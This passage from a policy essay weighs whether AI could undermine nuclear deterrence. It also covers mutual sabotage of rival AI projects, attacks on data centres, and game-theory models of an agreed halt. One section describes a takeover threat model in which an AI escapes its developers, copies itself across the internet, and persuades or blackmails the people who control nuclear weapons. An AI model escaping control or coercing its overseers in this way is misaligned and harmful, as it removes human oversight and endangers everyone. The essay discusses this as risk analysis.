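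The 37% figure assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but real failures often have a common cause. If a single hidden flaw in the attacker's data determined whether all 100 attacks succeeded or all failed, the chance of total success would be 99%, with a 1% chance that the whole arsenal survived. In a more realistic case between these two, there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw ruins the entire plan, and otherwise each attack has a 99.9% chance of success. The chance of destroying any one target then falls from 99% to about 98%, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 37% to about 89%.

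Compounding is therefore a weaker argument against superintelligence than it first appears. One AI directing every part of an attack might succeed everywhere or fail everywhere. Defenders can reduce the risk that it succeeds everywhere by relying on several kinds of weapon, so that a method for finding submarines cannot also be used to find trucks. But the calculation also strengthens Fearon's point about testing. The attacker would need to know whether the chance of a shared flaw was 2% or 40%, and could not find out without attacking.

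Missile defence would also raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops nine out of ten, that chance rises from 37% to about 90%. But if the survivor is a submarine with 200 warheads, about 20 get through. Fearon discusses the first strike and the perfect defence mostly as separate problems. An attacker might combine an imperfect first strike with an imperfect defence, though the combination would still have to work against the most heavily armed survivor.

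### Could one side outbuild the other?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers or make an effective missile shield possible, and they also cite "unknown unknowns." Aschenbrenner fears the same threats to the second strike. Both present these as possibilities, and Fearon can answer each with a countermeasure.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains why the countermeasures might fail. Pimpale thinks nuclear arsenals have been safe mainly because overcoming them costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side with missiles can afford to build more than the other side can stop. But if AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, the leading country's interceptors might cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The rival could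 then fall further behind even while adding weapons.

This is a better argument than a list of wonder weapons because it does not require a scientific miracle, but its figures are less convincing. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but lowering an interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and even that looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI eliminated those expenses, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from manufacturing and materials.

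Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so China's engineers would soon have similar help from AI. The cost advantage would last only if the lead widened, as it might during an intelligence recursion.

Time is a more serious problem for defenders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish the first in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. According to the paper, constant innovation could probably still preserve a country's ability to retaliate, though at the risk of an arms race. But if a rival could put a breakthrough to use in two years, a response that took a decade could come long afterward.

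The attacker would have to build physical systems too, and a worldwide submarine-tracking system would be hard to hide and slow to deploy. Lalwani nevertheless conceded on 80,000 Hours that a very rapid AI takeoff could really change the calculation. Fearon's case is strong if new abilities appear over a decade but much weaker if they appear within months, especially if they need little new hardware.

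A state might not launch a first strike even if it had a real chance of success. Winter-Levy noted that the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. It never attacked, which fits Fearon's guess that leaders would seldom think a first strike worth the risk. This was not a full test, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

### Gorillas and viruses

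Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon twice. They acknowledge his argument that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence, but reply that fear of a first strike, justified or not, might make governments quick to fire. They answer him more directly later, when discussing loss of control of AI. They take his doubts about defining superintelligence to be his reason for discounting the danger, and reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, citing viruses as an example.

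This is slightly unfair to Fearon, who raised those doubts to explain why he looked for limits instead. But the reply exposes a weakness in his reasoning about first strikes. More than once, he cannot see how an AI could succeed and infers that success is unlikely. By his conclusion, he has gone from "not likely" to saying that AGI "will not" repeal the nuclear revolution, though his evidence better supports the more cautious claim.

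Rendall and colleagues also suggest that humans wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm them might be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla could not have foreseen the rifle. However, greater intelligence does not make everything predictable, since humans still cannot predict a coin toss, and gorillas never had a weapon that could destroy human cities. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that any list of threats and countermeasures is complete, but a government cannot use it to estimate how likely the unlisted threats are.

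Rendall and colleagues think it would be foolish to ignore such dangers even if fears of them are probably unfounded. Fearon argues that a decisive AI weapon is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. A government that put the chance of such a weapon at 5% could accept both arguments. It would spend heavily to protect its submarines and command systems but would not start a war.

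### An AI with aims of its own

Fearon's argument covers what one state could do to another, and he takes no position on AI that acts for itself. Nuclear deterrence works on leaders who have cities, armies and their own power to lose, but an AI that had escaped control would have no capital city to bomb. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, so some of the targets for retaliation might be in the retaliating government's own data centres.

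Such an AI might not need to disarm anyone, either. It could persuade or blackmail the people who control the weapons, the one threat Fearon admits he has no answer to. A race could worsen the problem by encouraging governments to let AI make launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation, and doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge. A government that put AI into its nuclear command system would lose some of the separation that Fearon's defence against hacking relies on.

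His case against racing holds despite this gap and may even be stronger for it. If winning would not let the United States dominate China, it has less to gain from racing, and it would still risk losing control of the AI. His case against attacking a rival's AI project holds only in part. He gives Chinese leaders good reason to doubt that an American superintelligence could disarm China on Washington's orders. But their submarines would not protect them from a system that escaped its American developers, so fear of an escape would still give them a reason to sabotage the project.

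## Does threatening sabotage prevent war or invite it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that a government with a reason to sabotage a rival's AI project would improve security by announcing the threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND disagreed within days, in March 2025, and Mazarr restated their case in 2026.

Several critics on the AI risk side were nearly as doubtful. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compared MAIM point by point with nuclear deterrence. David Abecassis questioned whether sabotage would harm its victim enough. Jason Ross Arnold wrote *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) for AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all of them in September 2025.

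| Objection | At RAND | On the AI risk side |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many targets | Mazarr | Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt more generally that attacks would work |
| Nobody can see when to strike | Mazarr | Wildeford and Delaney; Arnold |
| Stopping costs as much as suffering an attack | Rehman and colleagues | Abecassis |
| Whoever finishes first can block the attack | Mazarr | Arnold comes closest, with a breakthrough that rivals notice too late |
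| Mutual watching makes both sides trigger-happy | Rehman and colleagues | Arnold |
| A recursion could be over before anyone reacts | Mazarr expects the opposite, a gradual advance | Abecassis; Arnold |

The two communities did not reach all of this independently. Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that some of their points build on the RAND commentary, and Arnold calls that commentary excellent. The last row most clearly comes from people who work on AI professionally.

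### Hundreds of targets

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild a wrecked data centre or move its training elsewhere. The victim might also deter the attack. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so even a Chinese hack of an American AI project could carry some risk of nuclear war.

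Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on a few things that are easy to disrupt: huge data centres, laboratories with lax security, and a chip supply that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting them would take time and money that a country in an AI race would rather spend on AI.

The two sides are counting different targets. An attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites to cripple a national AI industry, but far fewer to stop one intelligence recursion that needs an exceptional concentration of chips. For now, Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument about that narrower task. Their point about chip supply helps them less, because a blockade takes months to have an effect and a recursion already under way would run on chips it had. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually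 make giant data centres unnecessary. The number of targets would then rise towards Mazarr's figure.

### When to strike

Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold exists. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because a country can approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth fighting over, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable.

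Arnold argues that spies may struggle to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but watching them would have given little warning of DeepSeek's R1, which owed much to better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for analysts to follow, and it may be spread across a dozen or more laboratories. Spying adds a danger of its own, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

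Arnold worries that Washington could err in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture and do nothing until too late. Some invented figures show how hard the first error is to avoid. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. Spies would detect a real one 90% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so slightly more than half would be wrong. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, about one in six alarms would be wrong.

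Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent threat need not be precise. American generals have said they would respond with nuclear force to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. Delaney argues similarly that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet the uncertainty still restrains Russia. If talks fail to clarify a redline, Hendrycks and Khoja think early, limited sabotage can show where it lies.

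These examples involve acts that everyone can see. If a blackout hit Ohio, Washington would know, and it could take a week to decide what to do. A state threatening to stop a recursion has to act before the damage, based on evidence about what is happening inside someone else's computers. In that situation, states can tolerate vagueness about the response much more easily than uncertainty about the facts.

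Abecassis argued that the recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after recursion begins, and that inspections could support earlier redlines with wider safety margins. This is their best answer to the whole objection, but the inspections don't exist yet. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them, so the most dangerous period would come before inspections began, when governments would be basing their threats on ordinary espionage.

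### What a state gives up by stopping

Rehman and colleagues argued that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its AI programme, since halting would lose it as much as a successful attack, and the attack may fail. Abecassis made much the same argument. Mueller later added that a state losing the race might gladly trade its own AI sector for its rival's, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen, so even retaliation in kind might not deter it from sabotage.

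Hendrycks and Khoja reply in part that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. They also tie the worst threats to especially risky methods, above all recursion, so a state that avoided recursion could go on building and selling ordinary AI.

That second point affects whether a state races. Suppose, again with invented figures, that winning is worth 100 to the racing state and that sabotage has a 90% chance of working. If the state would have nothing left after stopping, racing is worth 10 on average and stopping is worth 0, so it races. If stopping short of recursion leaves it with an AI industry worth 20, it stops, even though the saboteur threatens no further punishment. But if sabotage has only a 50% chance of working, racing is worth 50, and the saboteur would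 have to threaten additional harm of more than 60 to make the state stop.

The reply therefore succeeds if sabotage is very likely to work and the redline is narrow and visible. Otherwise MAIM needs the kind of punishment its authors say is unnecessary. A quiet hack does little harm beyond the lost work and hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival ignored every earlier step, states could "justifiably consider sober next steps", which presumably means force on a larger scale.

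### Finishing first

Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Either side could then block the other's threat if it acted quickly enough. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this directly, and their closest reply is again that a recursion would last long enough for rivals to interrupt it.

Mazarr's point is a problem for him as well as for them. If superintelligence arrives as gradually as he expects, the winner probably couldn't block every kind of attack either, especially since Fearon doubts that superintelligence would neutralise nuclear weapons. The veto works only if superintelligence arrives suddenly and proves decisive, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

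In that world, though, it seriously weakens their scheme. A laboratory close to success would have strong reason to hurry and hide its work. Its rivals, knowing this, would want to strike earlier, when their evidence was weaker and false alarms were more common.

### A hair-trigger balance

Arnold calls the result a preemptive spiral. Each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to superintelligence, so it considers attacking first, and it knows the other side is thinking the same way. Rehman and colleagues had warned of the same danger when they wrote of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

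Hendrycks and Khoja agree that frightened states might attack on poor information, but they blame the race rather than their proposal. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that threats of sabotage are coercive, because they regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. A government pleading self-defence would therefore have to show that the danger was imminent, and would again face the problem that the threshold is invisible.

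RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to the claim that rivals end up sabotaging each other by default. It models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever its rival does, though both would gain by cooperating. For illustration, say that each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. A country that chooses sabotage gets 4 points instead of 3 against a peaceful rival and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one, so both choose it and end up with 1 each. In RAND's model, adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse.

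The conclusion follows from the payoffs, so the model mainly shows what someone has to believe to expect sabotage. It is also consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that rivals may drift into sabotaging each other, and with Rehman and colleagues' claim that the option of striking first may make that more dangerous.

The remaining dispute is largely about whether states would attack one another's AI projects even without a doctrine of sabotage. If they would, announced steps and inspections could make the attacks rarer and milder. If they mostly would not, the doctrine would add a danger that barely existed before.

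### When states attack to stop a rival's rise

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND identify four factors that shape a state's decision to attack: how it expects power to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. They apply these factors to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

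Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a finding that the risk of war is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Leaders who believed all this, and who thought they could use force without starting a general war, "might roll the iron dice". If AI spreads slowly, as Jeffrey Ding expects, a country that falls behind has time to catch up and little reason to use force.

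Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the country that is behind to restrain the one in front. A plausible explanation is that a country that already has AGI can see what it would lose, and may expect AGI to help it fight. It could even use the MAIM doctrine as an excuse to bomb a rival's AGI project, by calling the project a dangerous recursion and the attack self-defence.

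Results from a strategy game called Intelligence Rising suggest the opposite. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Players don't face the real consequences of war, so the game is better evidence that people consider such an attack than that a government would carry one out.

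In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in 2026, Stokes wrote that if a surprise breakthrough put China close to reaching AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before it is finished. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis had doubted that governments would have the foresight to think this way. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that national security analysts were already alert to the stakes. They look right about the analysts, at least in Washington, but it is unclear what a president would do.

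### Making an attack unattractive

Most of the argument is about whether to threaten an attack. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller instead considers how a country working on AGI could use denial, punishment and inducement to avoid being attacked.

With denial, a country pays most of the cost in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and the attacker can target any weak point that remains. Mueller adds in a footnote that denial works only if attacking is expensive. An army will not invade with a 2% chance of success, but a hacker facing the same odds may well keep trying.

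Mueller thinks the threat of punishment by nuclear and conventional forces already does much to deter a large strike on American or Chinese AI, which nobody could carry out anonymously. A small act of sabotage is harder to deter because the saboteur may expect to escape blame, though sabotage subtle enough to hide will usually do less damage. Explicit redlines can make threats more believable, but they also show a rival how far it can safely go.

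Inducement means making peace more attractive. Mueller recalls that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. Reassurance could make such a defeat less frightening, but promises work best when the benefits continue as long as both sides keep their commitments.

These approaches conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend leaving data centres exposed to reassure a rival, but a country that does this cannot also fortify them to deter attack. Mueller doubts that exposing them would be easy, because private companies own most American AI and much of it is redundant. He favours measures that serve several purposes, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks.

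Mueller mainly argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A Chinese government might not want to attack an American project even if it was about to succeed, because it might prefer to copy the result or doubt that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built. A government might also go to war over a breakthrough that never happened. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but admits that companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to oversell it and are much louder than the government.

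Delaney gives almost the opposite advice to anyone who favours MAIM, which is to make China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence and more worried about them. MAIM cannot deter anyone until leaders believe in superintelligence, but Burdette and Demelash argue that this belief makes war more likely. Clark sees this as a trap for everyone who advises governments about AI. Hendrycks could answer that leaders will come to believe it anyway, so they should agree on rules before they panic. That answer has become stronger since 2025 because keeping quiet is no longer much of an option. By November 2026, the military press was reporting forecasts of superintelligence as early as the following year.

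### Data centres under fire

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that states regarded launching missiles at data centres as "beyond the pale". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) has since described attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

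In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme, part of the conflict that later led to the Gulf attacks. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and inspectors had been able to measure how far it had enriched its uranium, whereas nobody can yet measure AI research in a similar way.

Pre-emption did not stay limited either. In March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a new round of war by striking Iran, Iranian drones attacked American data centres in neighbouring countries. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes an Iranian strategy of responding to military force with economic damage, which also targeted refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions.

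MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after Iranian drone attacks. Delaney counts a six-month delay as successful sabotage, and Iran achieved that at individual sites. The attacks did not stop Amazon, which told customers to move their data to other regions. They may also have affected where companies build. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease.

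In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the second strike in two days hit Russia's largest data centre, a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, and knocked several parts of it offline. The largest American AI data centre uses about 15 times as much power. Some observers seem to think the campaign achieved a lot, judging by the quotation Fortune used as a headline, *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

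These attacks show that data centres are easy to damage, as MAIM's proposers said, and that states at war will damage them. They are much weaker evidence about whether a threat of sabotage would keep the peace. The attackers were already fighting, which fits the observation in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and none of them was trying to interrupt an intelligence recursion. Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian data centres also did not deter Ukraine from hitting Russian ones.

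The Russian case also casts doubt on the idea that limited sabotage can show a rival where a redline lies. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes attacks that appeared to be aimed at Moscow's plans for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. Yandex provides cloud services throughout Russian life, so the drones hit ordinary customers along with any AI project. If outside observers can read the same campaign as retaliation or as an attempt to hold back Russian AI, a government whose data centre caught fire in peacetime might struggle to work out which activity it was meant to stop.

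## Would rival powers keep an agreement to stop?

Under an enforced halt, governments would not have to guess which of a rival's data centres threatened them. But each government would have to give up a technology that its rival might keep building in secret. Realists doubt that great powers would accept such an agreement, or keep it if they did.

### The realist objections

No court can make a rival power keep a treaty, so a government whose rival breaks one must punish the breach itself or live with it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, expects Washington to live with it. NIPP (2026) complains that American officials play down violations to protect the negotiating process, and go on observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped. It also doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical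 to their political goals. If NIPP is right, a halt could become harder to agree on as governments come to believe in superintelligence, because a government that fears its dangers will probably also believe in its power.

A government may also refuse a deal that leaves it better off if its rival gains more and could turn the difference into power. A halt in late 2026 would freeze an American lead of some months and a large American advantage in chips. Beijing might see the halt as a way to keep China in second place, while Washington might see it as abandoning a race it was winning.

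The remaining objection is that inspectors learn more than whether a country is keeping its promise, and it has the best-developed theory behind it.

Realists have mostly made these arguments about weapons in general, and long realist discussions of an AI halt are hard to find. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2019 chapter by Maurizio Tinnirello that applied offensive realism to AI, but it predates all the current proposals. They write only a few sentences about a moratorium themselves, asking whether states could verify one and would tolerate the monitoring. Some of the most explicit use of realism comes from advocates of restraint, who assume that governments care most about survival and conclude that racing is a mistake.

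The historical record is also less bleak than the theory. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, looks beyond the United States and Russia and finds that rivals have reached arms-control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. According to New Books Network's summary, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that social unrest or a change of leader can make a deal between adversaries possible.

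### When inspection gives away too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why arms control is exceedingly rare when two rivals could often get the same result by negotiating as by arming, and save the money. Fearon raised a similar puzzle about war.

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals fail to reach arms agreements mainly because of the need for monitoring. An agreement has to make each side's weapons visible enough to show that it is complying, but not so visible that the other side learns how to defeat it. For example, inspectors who visit every missile launcher to count them also learn where to aim. If the least access that would reassure one country is more than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal, even if both want one. An online appendix extends the model to cases in which both sides can arm, and the main results still hold.

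Technology can sometimes overcome the problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their long-range missiles partly because each could count the other's silos by satellite, without anyone entering them.

An essay in War on the Rocks applies this theory to verifying AI agreements. Some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. The essay cautions that rivals in an AI race may have no comparable reason for restraint if the winner might gain a lasting monopoly.

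### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost all technologies have civilian and military uses, but they differ in how easily an outsider can tell those uses apart and in how widely the technology has spread through a country's economy and armed forces.

If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access to be sure that nobody is cheating. If the technology is widely used, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. A technology with both features falls into what some security scholars call the "dead zone" for arms control.

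They place AI in that category in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The software that plans a delivery company's routes could also plan an army's, and nobody could tell which it was doing by looking at the building where it runs. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. States could admit those inspectors because a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. Inspectors of a leading AI model would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it.

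Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to push other weapons towards the dead zone. A warship needs cabins and life-support systems for its crew, which help others identify it. A cargo ship that steers itself could carry hidden missiles and look like any other cargo ship.

### A cartel instead of a treaty

They think governments could slow this drift by deliberately keeping military AI recognisable. Rocketry offers a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so anyone could tell the two apart.

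For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading states and companies. Its members would put a cryptographic mark in every military AI system, run these systems on separate hardware and networks, and make their decisions easier to audit than those of civilian systems. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI or receive security guarantees. Companies would join to win government contracts at premium prices, avoid exclusion from lucrative markets, and get official help with compliance costs.

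States have their own reasons to join such an agreement. Weapons deter better when rivals can see them, and governments that can tell military systems from civilian ones can still limit particular weapons later.

The cartel is more realistic than a universal treaty because it would serve the leaders' own interests. But a country that wanted to hide a military system would leave the mark off. To catch it, auditors would have to examine supposedly civilian systems, which brings back the problem of access.

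Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that their cartel can succeed only if no country can keep a secret lead for long or gain much from cheating, and if the first country to reach AGI does not get a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. Advocates of a halt are worried about a world in which those conditions fail. The cartel might therefore help to manage ordinary military AI, but Vaynman and Volpe do not offer it as a way to stop a race for superintelligence.

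Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same theory to defend a halt. They agree that states could not control AI in general. But they argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and that superintelligence has not spread through the economy because nobody has built it yet. Inspectors would also learn fewer military secrets if governments kept the biggest training sites away from the computers that run military AI.

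This is a good answer as long as the treaty covers every very large training run. Companies use the same kind of data centre to train the models they sell, so inspectors can judge a run's size much more easily than its purpose. Katzke and Futerman make a halt easier to verify by separating superintelligence from the rest of AI, but a ban that inspectors could check by size would also stop the companies' next products.

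### Temptation or mistrust?

Critics of a halt usually see the race, like mutual sabotage, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. But they argue that a well-informed government would not want to race.

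AI would give a country a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly and overcame nuclear deterrence. But developers would be most likely to lose control during a sudden improvement, and a rival about to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack. The rival might keep up by stealing the project's results, or use force if its spies could not get in. Even a superintelligence under firm control would give a few Americans the means to overthrow their own democracy.

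A government that believed all this would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected its rival to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, both sides holding back or both racing, because neither side gains by changing course alone. The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* seems to reverse the payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one side races. This makes holding back the better choice even against a racer, but the text describes an ordinary trust dilemma. With those payoffs switched, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

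Another of their examples is less encouraging. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. To change that decision, a treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by revising a prisoner's dilemma. At first each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of catastrophic risks, and the lone racer's score from 4 to 3, because AGI may not bring domination. Racing alone then scores no higher than mutual restraint. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but their conclusion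 depends on this tie, and if the lone racer scored even slightly above 3, countries would again have an incentive to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and call that case unrealistic.

### An illustration with invented figures

Set the risk of disaster aside for a moment, and let the payoffs to one country be these:

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
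|---|---|---|
| Country halts | 0 | −10 |
| Country races | 10 | −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better in both columns. If any race, by one country or both, carries a probability *p* of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 100, a lone racer's expected payoff is 10 − 100*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 10%, so racing alone is no longer better than a joint halt.

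If the rival is already racing, however, the disaster may happen even if the country halts. The country's payoff is −2 − 100*p* if it races and −10 − 100*p* if it halts, so racing is better by 8 points at any level of risk. The country would now rather halt if its rival does, but it still does not want to be the only one that stops. How confident it must be that its rival will halt depends on the risk.

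| Probability of disaster | Racing alone | Both racing | Confidence needed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −7 | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 0 | −12 | Complete |
| 15% | −5 | −17 | 62% |
| 20% | −10 | −22 | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | −52 | 17% |

Inspections could plausibly give a country 44% confidence that its rival had stopped. They would not help if the country put the danger at 5%, because it would then race even if it were sure that its rival had stopped.

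Both governments must also see the danger. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing will race, and Washington, knowing this, will race too. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended, so Washington could just as easily be the less worried government.

The result changes if a second racer adds more than eight percentage points to the risk of disaster. A country then does better to halt even if its rival keeps racing.

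### What the published models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same division between temptation and mistrust in a more general model. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a probability *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

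(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival is careful. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, that gain is 16. If the harm from the shared danger is less than 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the harm is greater, it is also stable for both countries to be careful, provided each expects the other to be.

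Their model assumes that somebody builds AGI either way, so it describes an agreement to slow down rather than to stop. It also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. In a version with many rounds, a country that breaks the agreement can expect its rival to accelerate from then on. That threat deters cheating best when AGI is probably far away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI might arrive in the next round, a country that cheats may win before its rival can punish it. Forecasts of superintelligence by 2027 therefore weaken one of the main reasons to cooperate, unless they also make governments more afraid.

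Philip Root, who modelled mutual sabotage for RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play, which worsens competition between the United States and China in his games. He finds conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible worlds. In "Safe Harmony", both countries do best to pause, and in "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each will pause only if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leading country pauses while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. The outcome depends on how far apart the countries are, how much the winner gains, how sure they are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad a loss of control would be. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none.

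In their model, two evenly matched rivals in a winner-take-all race will each join a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. This assumes that both are fairly sure the technology is possible. If a catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each does better to pause even if the other races. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can then be confident of winning by racing.

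A government that feared extinction could easily exceed those thresholds. But in this model a country that pauses can still win. Evenly matched rivals have equal chances if both pause, and a country that pauses against a racer has about an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence first, with no risk of catastrophe. The "pause" is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to the prohibition that Scher and colleagues propose, under which nobody wins. So the model supports a temporary halt that ends in safe AI better than it supports one that might last decades.

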